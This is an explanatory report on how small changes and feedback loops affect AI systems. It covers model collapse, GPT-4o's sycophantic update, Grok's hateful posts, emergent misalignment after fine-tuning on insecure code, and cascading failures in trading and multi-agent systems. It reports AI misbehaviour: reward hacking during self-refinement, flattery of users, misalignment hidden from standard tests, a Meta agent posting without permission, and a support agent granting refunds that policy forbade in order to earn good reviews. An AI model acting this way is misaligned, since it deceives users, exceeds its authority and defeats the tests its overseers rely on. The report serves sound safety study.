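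Different songs became hits in different copies of the site, and the gap between hits and failures was wider where visitors could see download counts. Both effects were stronger when the site ranked the songs by downloads. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. This is direct evidence of path dependence, because the copies differed only in their visitors and in what those visitors happened to choose.

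Modern recommender systems also use personal predictions and regular retraining, so the experiment doesn't show how strong their feedback loops are. Ferrara (2023) argues in *The Butterfly Effect in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that recommendations based on past behaviour can reinforce people's existing preferences, reduce the variety of what they see and contribute to polarization. This is plausible, but he gives no figures for the size of the effect. People also choose similar things repeatedly without recommendations, so a narrow viewing history alone doesn't prove that a loop exists. The retailer could show the two returns articles in random order to a random 5% of help-page visitors. Their clicks would show which article customers prefer when neither is favoured by its position.

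### Training on generated text

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the web, where a growing share of the text was written by earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that repeated training on a model's own output can cause model collapse, in which each generation loses more of the original data's variety until the models become useless. Rare material is the most likely to be lost. If a phrase occurs in one text out of 10,000 and a model reproduces it at that rate, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 generated texts will not contain it, in which case a model trained only on those texts cannot learn it.

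Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that such studies usually replace all the old data with new output, even though old data stay available in practice. They trained successive language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, errors on test stories increased with each generation. When the output was added to the original stories and all earlier output, errors stayed level or fell.

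The larger amount of data does not explain the difference. In a control experiment, the dataset grew at the same rate but contained only generated text, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. A simplified mathematical model gives the same ranking. The table shows the approximate error, with the first generation's error set to 1.

| Training data | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
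|---|---|---|
| New output replaces all earlier data | 10 | 100 |
| New output replaces all earlier data, and the dataset grows | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| New output joins the original data and earlier output | at most 1.55 | at most 1.63 |

In the first row, every generation adds the same error. In the second, generation i adds 1/i, and the total grows slowly but without limit. In the third, generation i adds 1/i², and the total never exceeds 1.65.

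The results were weaker for a model that generated pictures of faces. Keeping the original photographs slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. In the language experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiments show what happens when a fixed original dataset stays in use, but not whether human writing has some special value.

Papers from 2026 still differ on how much real data a model needs in training. *The Deterministic Horizon* proves, for a simple statistical model, that completely replacing real data with synthetic data causes collapse, and argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that stability requires a high enough share of real data. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as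 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Suppose that a model estimates an average, and that a share s of its training data comes from the previous model. Each generation then multiplies an inherited error by s, just as retraining multiplied the gap between the two banks by a. Each generation also adds a new sampling error with variance v, so the total variance approaches

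v / (1 − s²)

With s = 1, meaning no real data, the error grows without limit. With 1% real data, its variance levels off at about 50 times that of a single generation, and with 50% real data, at 1.33 times. In this example, 1% real data is enough to prevent runaway growth but not to keep the model accurate. The 0.1% result is about whether more data keeps improving a model, and a model can stop improving with more data without getting worse in every generation.

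Other work also supports the view that collapse is avoidable but generated data can still lower quality. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review that shares its main title with the 2020 paper, describes a proof that retraining converges if little enough generated data enters later training sets. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data prevents collapse but can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists adding fresh real data in each round as an alternative to keeping old data. The models in the story experiments were far smaller than commercial ones, so they can't show how large the loss of quality is in current systems.

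### A loop without retraining

A loop can also form while a system is in use, without changing the model's parameters. Suppose the retailer's assistant drafts a reply, a second language model grades it, and the assistant revises the draft to get a better grade. If the grader gives too much credit for apologies, each revision may add another apology and raise the grade without telling the customer where the parcel is.

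*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studies this kind of loop. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure, and researchers usually observe it in training. In this study, the evaluator's scores kept rising over repeated revisions while human ratings of quality stalled or fell. The effect was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, which suggests that more capable models may be less prone to it, but two models from 2024 or earlier are weak evidence about current ones.

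The grader's bias stays the same, but its influence on the text grows with each revision. An undeserved half-point for an apology would hardly matter in a single draft, but over ten revisions the assistant can earn it repeatedly. The retailer could limit the damage by allowing only one or two revisions and having people compare the first and last drafts in a sample of cases.

### Do small biases become large disparities?

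Ferrara argues that small biases in an AI system's data or design can grow into large and unexpected disparities between groups of people. He also allows that a larger initial bias might have less dramatic consequences. To show amplification, a study would have to measure the bias at two points, in comparable units, and find that it had grown. Ferrara's three real-world examples don't do this:

- **Facial recognition.** Commercial systems made more errors on women and on people with darker skin, which Ferrara attributes to their underrepresentation in the training data. He doesn't show that the imbalance was small, and his account includes no step in which it grew.
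- **Health care.** A widely used algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, because it used the cost of care as a measure of need. This was a basic design decision that affected every patient, so it is hard to call it a small initial bias.
- **Hiring.** A recruiting tool favoured men after training on ten years of applications, most of them from men. The bias in the data was large from the start.

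In his section on language models, he says only that small changes in training data could produce large biases, and he gives no measured case. The policing loop is his best example, since both Lum and Isaac and Ensign and colleagues show growth from one round to the next in simulations. However, Jabri's field data suggest that for some crimes the feedback works in the opposite direction.

A bias can also grow without a loop if a threshold is applied to the biased scores. Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, but one group's risk scores are half a standard deviation too low, and a care programme admits everyone above a certain score. If the scores in each group are normally distributed and the programme admits 3% of the correctly scored group, it admits only about 0.9% of the other. A moderate difference in average scores becomes a more than threefold difference in admission rates.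 Something like this may have happened in the health-care case, where the score determined access to extra care. A lower cut-off would have narrowed the ratio but left the scores biased, while a direct measure of illness would have addressed the cause.

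## Why can a small change by the developer alter behaviour widely?

A developer who edits an assistant's instructions, training or servers can change the replies to every customer, even on subjects unrelated to the edit, whereas a customer who rewords a question affects only their own conversation. In 2025 OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each had to explain a change that went wrong. Researchers also found that year that training a model on a few thousand examples of insecure code can make it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

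### Entanglement

An engineer can often rewrite one part of an ordinary program without changing the rest. This is harder in a system that learns from data, because training adjusts all its weights together. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Suppose the retailer predicts how late a parcel will be from two estimates, one by the courier and one by the warehouse:

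predicted delay = w₁ × courier's estimate + w₂ × warehouse's estimate

A model might predict delivery delays as a weighted sum of two estimates, one from the courier and one from the warehouse, with each quantity measured as a difference from its average. Actual delays have a variance of 1, and each estimate equals the actual delay plus an independent error, also with a variance of 1. The weights that minimise the mean squared error are then 1/3 and 1/3. If the courier improves its tracking and cuts the variance of its error to 0.25, the best weights after retraining are 2/3 for the courier and 1/6 for the warehouse. The warehouse's weight halves even though the warehouse changed nothing. The mean squared error also halves, from 0.33 to 0.17, but the predictions may get worse at Christmas if only the warehouse takes public holidays into account.

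An improved input can even harm a model that nobody retrains. Suppose an outside company supplies a risk score that is always 0.05 too low, and the retailer's fraud model has learned to add 0.05. If the supplier corrects the mistake without telling anyone, the model still adds 0.05, so some honest customers cross the 0.30 line and have to wait for a person to review them. Sculley and colleagues warn about such silent corrections and suggest using a frozen copy of the input until someone has checked the new version.

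They also point out that a better component can make a combined system worse. If the retailer averages two models whose errors are independent and each have a variance of 1, the average's error variance is 0.5. Suppose an update cuts the first model's error variance to 0.8 but gives its errors a correlation of 0.5 with the second model's. The average's error variance then rises to 0.67.

The paper describes these problems from experience at Google and doesn't measure how common they are. The slogan is also too strong if taken literally, since a change can affect every output without noticeably altering most of them. But a change to a language model can easily have side effects, because the model uses the same parameters for refunds, recipes and medical questions.

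### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first explained that the company had wanted to make the default personality more intuitive and had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributed the problem to a combination of changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. A thumbs-down usually means that something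 went wrong, so this seemed sensible, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A small change in the weight a developer gives to user ratings can alter a model's behaviour widely. Suppose the main reward signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If the total reward is the main score plus w times the user rating, the candid reply leads by 0.1 − 0.4w. It is ahead by 0.02 when w is 0.2 and behind by 0.02 when w is 0.3. At the higher weight, training makes flattery more likely wherever the same trade-off arises.

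OpenAI's automated tests before the launch generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users, and the small group seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI chose to trust the test results over the expert testers' impressions.

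The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new training had rewarded the model for getting good ratings. A model that had learned to please raters would probably do well on the test.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

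OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that adds the changes one at a time. The new reward signal might have caused most of the sycophancy by itself, or it might have been harmless without the other changes.

### Grok's old instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the code that Grok depends on. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the change accidentally brought back outdated instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without any prompting. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

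xAI then experimented with the instructions to find out which lines were responsible, and blamed three. One told Grok to say things as they are and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. The company concluded that these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values, and to reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

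The instruction about tone made Grok's behaviour depend heavily on the posts it was answering. It would call for a reply in the same tone as the thread, whether polite or hateful. If Grok's reply became part of the thread, it could push the next reply in the same direction.

The old instructions may not fully explain Grok's behaviour. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend. The new text included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed as well. xAI's experiments can show that the three lines mattered in Grok, but not that they would have the same effect in another model.

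### Faults in Anthropic's servers

Answers can get worse even if the developer changes neither the model nor its instructions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models.

The first began on 5 August 2025, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, which unintentionally sent more traffic to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. For the retailer's assistant, the same shares would mean a rise from 40,000 to 800,000 messages a day.

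About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Their later messages were then likely to go to the same server, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

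The third fault was hidden until engineers removed a workaround for a different problem. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that some of its servers occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could identify different tokens as the most likely. Engineers added a workaround, then in August 2025 rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. The fault it had been hiding was in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

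Anthropic normally tests changes on benchmarks and releases them to a small group first. Its tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which makes a fault harder to see in a test that scores only the final answer. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with a routine change to its traffic.

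### Insecure code and malicious advice

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

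They also trained a model on similar data in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. That model showed no broad misalignment in their tests. So the flaws in the code were not enough to cause the effect, and whether the answer deceived the user seemed to matter.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. Asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

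The effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

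If a model deceived in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift would be 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The table shows each model's average shift and the change in its score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Average shift | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
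| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Models trained on the same questions with good answers had shifts near zero, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain these results. Model size doesn't explain the differences between models either. Some of Ministral's large shift may reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8-27B may look immune only because the training method reached a smaller part of its unusual architecture.

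The original insecure code had surprisingly little effect in this study. Averaged over the eight models, it produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight standard questions, although it did raise discrimination by 0.18 on the scale above. The strength of the training may be one reason. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually increased as a model learned its narrow dataset more thoroughly.

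Measured rates of misalignment also depend on how answers are graded. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) graded the same answers in several ways. The misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which language model acted as judge and whether borderline scores counted. A difference of a few points between two studies is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

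### Why would bad code lead to bad advice?

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already learned from its original training text, which contains many characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character would plausibly write insecure code without a warning, so strengthening it helps the model match new training data that contains such code. The same character also gives malicious advice about money and health, so the change spreads to those subjects.

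Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal values down into features, many of which correspond to a recognizable kind of text. Among the features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning, the one with the most influence on misalignment was normally active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the researchers traced the features to web pages about villains and domination.

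These experiments are good evidence that such features can cause the behaviour, but fine-tuning may also weaken earlier safety training. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless but odd datasets, one about unpopular aesthetic preferences and the other full of toilet humour. In their tests, 5.9% and 4.5% of its coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned. A misalignment rate of about 5% after training on bad advice is therefore not enough to show that the model became misaligned because the advice was bad.

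Loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

Neither explanation accounts for why the model doesn't just learn to write bad code and otherwise stay the same. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found training reaches a general solution more easily than a narrow one. They tried several schedules for how fast the model learns, hoping one would teach it to give risky financial advice equally well while leaving it better behaved elsewhere. They found no meaningful improvement. They tested one model on one dataset, so a different method might still succeed.

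### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Real training data usually mix a few bad examples with many good ones. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure. Retraining a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misaligned answers.

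In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that such remedies can hide the problem. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the standard questions twice, the second time with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Insecure code in training data | Model | Normal questions | Answers formatted as code |
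|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Similarly, when 20% of the training recipes were poisonous and all of those contained fish, GPT-4o behaved well on general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Further training on 10,000 good conversations did not fully fix models that had learned from insecure code, and they could still misbehave when a prompt resembled that code. Even the educational dataset had this effect in GPT-4.1, though the original tests had missed it.

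So a developer who adds good data can't tell from a clean test result whether the bad behaviour has gone or only become rarer and more specific. If the retailer fine-tuned its assistant on old staff replies, and the replies about one brand of shoes were dishonest, a general test might not reveal the problem unless it included questions about that brand.

### Random starting values

To train a new neural network, the developer's software gives the network's parameters random values and then shows it the training examples in random order. Two developers who use the same data and settings can therefore end up with different networks.

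Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Training Trajectories Are Highly Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, made extremely small changes to otherwise identical training runs. Changes early in training reliably made the runs diverge, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Training resembles a Pólya urn in this respect, since early draws from the urn tend to affect its final mix of colours more than later draws do.

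Networks with very different parameters can do the same thing. For example, swapping two units in a network along with all their connections changes the parameters but not the output. So besides measuring the distance between the two sets of parameters, the researchers matched up corresponding units and measured the loss barrier, the extra error that comes from blending two networks by averaging their parameters in various proportions. If each network has an error of 0.2 but a half-and-half blend has an error of 1.5, the barrier is about 1.3. A high barrier suggests that training has found two separate solutions.

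Different trained models may give the same answers in practice. A developer can have problems when the models agree on the test data but differ elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the training method don't determine which of many equally good models will result.

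Two features are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose a parcel's delivery time in days always equals its distance in hundreds of kilometres, and the courier's fee in tens of pounds is always the same number. A model predicts

delivery time = w₁ × distance + w₂ × fee

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Because the two inputs are always equal, standard training changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them never changes. If w₁ starts 0.8 higher than w₂, the model ends up with w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.1. If w₂ starts 0.8 higher, the final values are swapped.

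Both models correctly predict five days for a parcel going 500 km. When the courier introduces a flat fee of £10, the first model predicts 4.6 days and the second 1.4, although the parcel still takes five. No test on the old data could have distinguished the two models.

In this simple model, the starting difference persists but doesn't grow. In a large network, the divergence that Kwok and colleagues observed can add to the problem, since an extremely small change may determine which of the equally good solutions training finds. They did not study whether the results harm users.

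Random variation also limits what the fine-tuning studies can show. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once on each dataset. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-4B had average shifts of 0.220 and 0.217, so a repeat could easily reverse their order. Dubiński and colleagues trained three to six versions of each mixture, which makes their main results more reliable.

### Were these changes small?

Grok's three lines were short, but they were instructions on how to behave, and they were part of the context for every reply. A chatbot that matches the tone of hateful posts is following such an instruction literally, so someone who had read the lines with a hateful thread in mind might have predicted the result. The main surprise was that the old instructions were active.

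A new reward signal can influence every answer a model learns from. OpenAI nevertheless expected its April release to be "a fairly subtle update", because it judged the update by how much its staff expected users to notice. That was a poor guide to how much the training goal had changed, and the company has since concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch.

Six thousand examples are very few compared with all the text a language model learns from. But in the original experiment they made up the entire fine-tuning dataset, and every one trained the model to do something harmful. The same number of good answers had no such effect, so the content of the examples mattered more than their number. The breadth of the result is hard to explain because nothing in the data mentioned Nazis or bank robbery.

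The change to the model can be small when measured by how many numbers training can adjust. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and colleagues that produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, an add-on that alters a single table of parameters in a very restricted way. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, such an adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. This fits the idea that the malicious character was already in the model and needed only strengthening. Still, a few numbers can have a large effect if training can make them large.

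Anthropic's traffic change mainly increased the scale of an existing fault, by sending up to 20 times as many requests to the wrong servers. Removing the workaround is a better example of a small change with a disproportionate effect, because the engineers had good reason to think the code no longer did anything.

A developer can test whether a system is unusually sensitive or an edit is more important than it looks by comparing the edit's effect with that of neutral edits of similar length. Suppose the retailer adds the line "Keep the customer happy" to its assistant's instructions, and refunds rise by 10%. If ten neutral lines leave refunds unchanged, the assistant is responding to the new line's meaning, and the retailer should reword it. If the neutral lines also raise or lower refunds by several per cent, rewording that line won't be enough.

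## How do faults spread between connected systems?

The retailer's assistant depends on systems that other people run, such as the courier's tracking service and the payment company. If the courier's system wrongly marks a day's parcels as lost, the assistant may refund thousands of customers whose parcels are still on their way. How far such a fault spreads depends on how the systems are connected and whether anyone can understand what is happening and interrupt it. Researchers studied this problem in nuclear plants and financial markets long before companies began connecting AI agents.

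### Perrow's two conditions

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents even if their parts are good and their staff are competent. These systems combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that a change in one part affects others so directly and quickly that people have little chance to step in.

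Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several minor faults combined and a light on the control panel wrongly indicated that a stuck valve had closed. Complexity is less dangerous when there is time to respond, as in a university, where most decisions can wait a week. A system that can fail quickly, such as a dam, is also less dangerous if engineers understand fairly well how its parts affect one another.

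Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin replied to Perrow with research on what they called high-reliability organizations. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear plant and US Navy aircraft carriers, which seemed to be both complex and tightly coupled but had few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup staff and equipment, and a habit of reporting mistakes. On the carriers, authority also moved from the highest-ranking person to the most knowledgeable one when work became hectic. Perrow had thought such flexibility was hard to combine with the strict central control that tight coupling requires.

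Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses behind an apparently excellent safety record and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better. But the theory is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes it easy to decide after an accident that a system had too much of both.

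### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Staff at the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion in total. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company's program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

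The regulators identified this sale as the trigger. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. For example, if traders passing the same contracts around raise the volume from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the volume raises its target from 4,500 contracts a minute to 9,000.

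The fall in E-Mini futures spread to shares through traders who profit from price gaps between the two markets. Many automated firms stopped trading when prices moved abnormally, which protected them but removed buyers from the market. Some shares sold for a cent. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover. Many shares kept trading at wildly abnormal prices until about 3 p.m., and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

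The exchange disputed the regulators' account, noting that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. That is a weak objection, because much of the volume came from traders reselling the same contracts. In 2015 US authorities blamed the London trader Navinder Sarao, who had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to this form of market manipulation, known as spoofing, but Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later reconstructed the order book and found it unlikely that he had caused the crash. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, so their ordinary behaviour was enough to turn heavy selling into a crash.

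### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes what happened. Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The servers still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, but did not retest the function.

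In July 2012, engineers added a new function and reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and no one checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

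The missed server started the failure, and the broken order count made it larger. No automatic control stopped the losses. The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. Before the market opened, the system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but the firm didn't treat such messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

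The first attempt at a repair made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. The losses ended only when people shut the system down. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), the software engineer Hochstein predicts that when companies let AI agents deal with outages, the agents will similarly try to fix a problem they don't understand, make it worse, and leave people with a harder problem. This is a forecast, but the Knight incident shows that people can make the same mistake without AI.

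### An answer on Meta's forum

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted a wrong answer on an internal forum, and an employee who acted on it exposed large amounts of company and user data to engineers who weren't authorized to see them. According to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, an employee had asked a technical question on the forum, and a colleague used the agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer without asking the colleague for permission.

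The exposure lasted about two hours. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* credits the story to The Information and says that Meta confirmed an incident and gave it the company's second-highest severity rating. Meta told reporters that "no user data was mishandled". It also said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer could have avoided the exposure by knowing better or making other checks.

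The outline of the Meta incident is fairly well documented, but the technical details are not. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* still describes the events as allegations, and ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off Script* says Meta had not published a detailed account. Nobody outside the company knows what the advice was, why one employee could expose so much data, or how the exposure ended.

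The agent posted the answer without permission, and the answer was incorrect. A rule requiring approval would have helped only if the colleague had noticed the mistake. This chain was more loosely coupled than Knight's servers because the forum gave a person a chance to intervene, but that person passed the error on.

Misconfigured tests also let AI agents reach real organizations in 2026, as Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, reports.

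### Extra cans and generous refunds

Two other stories about small causes come from a 2026 CNBC report on "silent failure at scale". In one, a drinks manufacturer introduced holiday labels that its AI system didn't recognize. The system treated the cans as a sign of an error and kept ordering more production, which left the company with several hundred thousand extra cans. In the other, a customer talked an AI customer-service agent into a refund that the company's policy didn't allow, then left a good review. The agent began approving more such refunds, apparently to earn more good reviews.

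Both stories are plausible but poorly documented. CNBC got the first from the security chief of CBTS, an IT services company, and the second from an IBM executive. It did not name either affected company or publish any logs or technical reports. Articles that repeat the stories add no independent evidence.

The refund story doesn't explain how a review could affect the agent's later decisions. A language model doesn't normally learn from a review after a conversation ends, so the company must have retrained the agent, stored the review where the agent could read it, or connected the two in some other way. Without knowing which, nobody can tell whether good reviews caused the later refunds.

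### Errors passed from agent to agent

Companies increasingly divide a task among several agents, each of which reads what another has written. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that these systems can fail in ways that the individual agents do not, because feedback between agents can amplify a fault.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified the failures of seven multi-agent frameworks. They developed 14 categories of failure from 150 records of agents at work, and annotators agreed closely on how to apply them (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The final dataset contains more than 1,600 records. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reproduces figures from an earlier version with about 200 records, in which 42% of the failures came from how people had specified the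 system, 37% from poor coordination between agents and 21% from inadequate checking.

These are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often the systems fail or how far an error spreads. They do suggest that a better model won't prevent every failure. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that a badly structured organization can fail even if its members are highly capable, which is close to Perrow's argument.

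In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong numbers in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports, to see what happened to each error. A researcher agent extracted figures from company documents, an analyst made calculations, a writer turned the results into prose, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text. Suppose the researcher gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst then calculates an 8.3% rise that never happened, the writer blames supply problems, and the reviewer approves the paragraph because it is well argued.

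Singh and Pawar planted the errors in the first agent's output, then looked for them after each agent ran. One method asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious claims without seeing the source documents, and the other compared numbers with reference values.

| Output checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by comparing numbers | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
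| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

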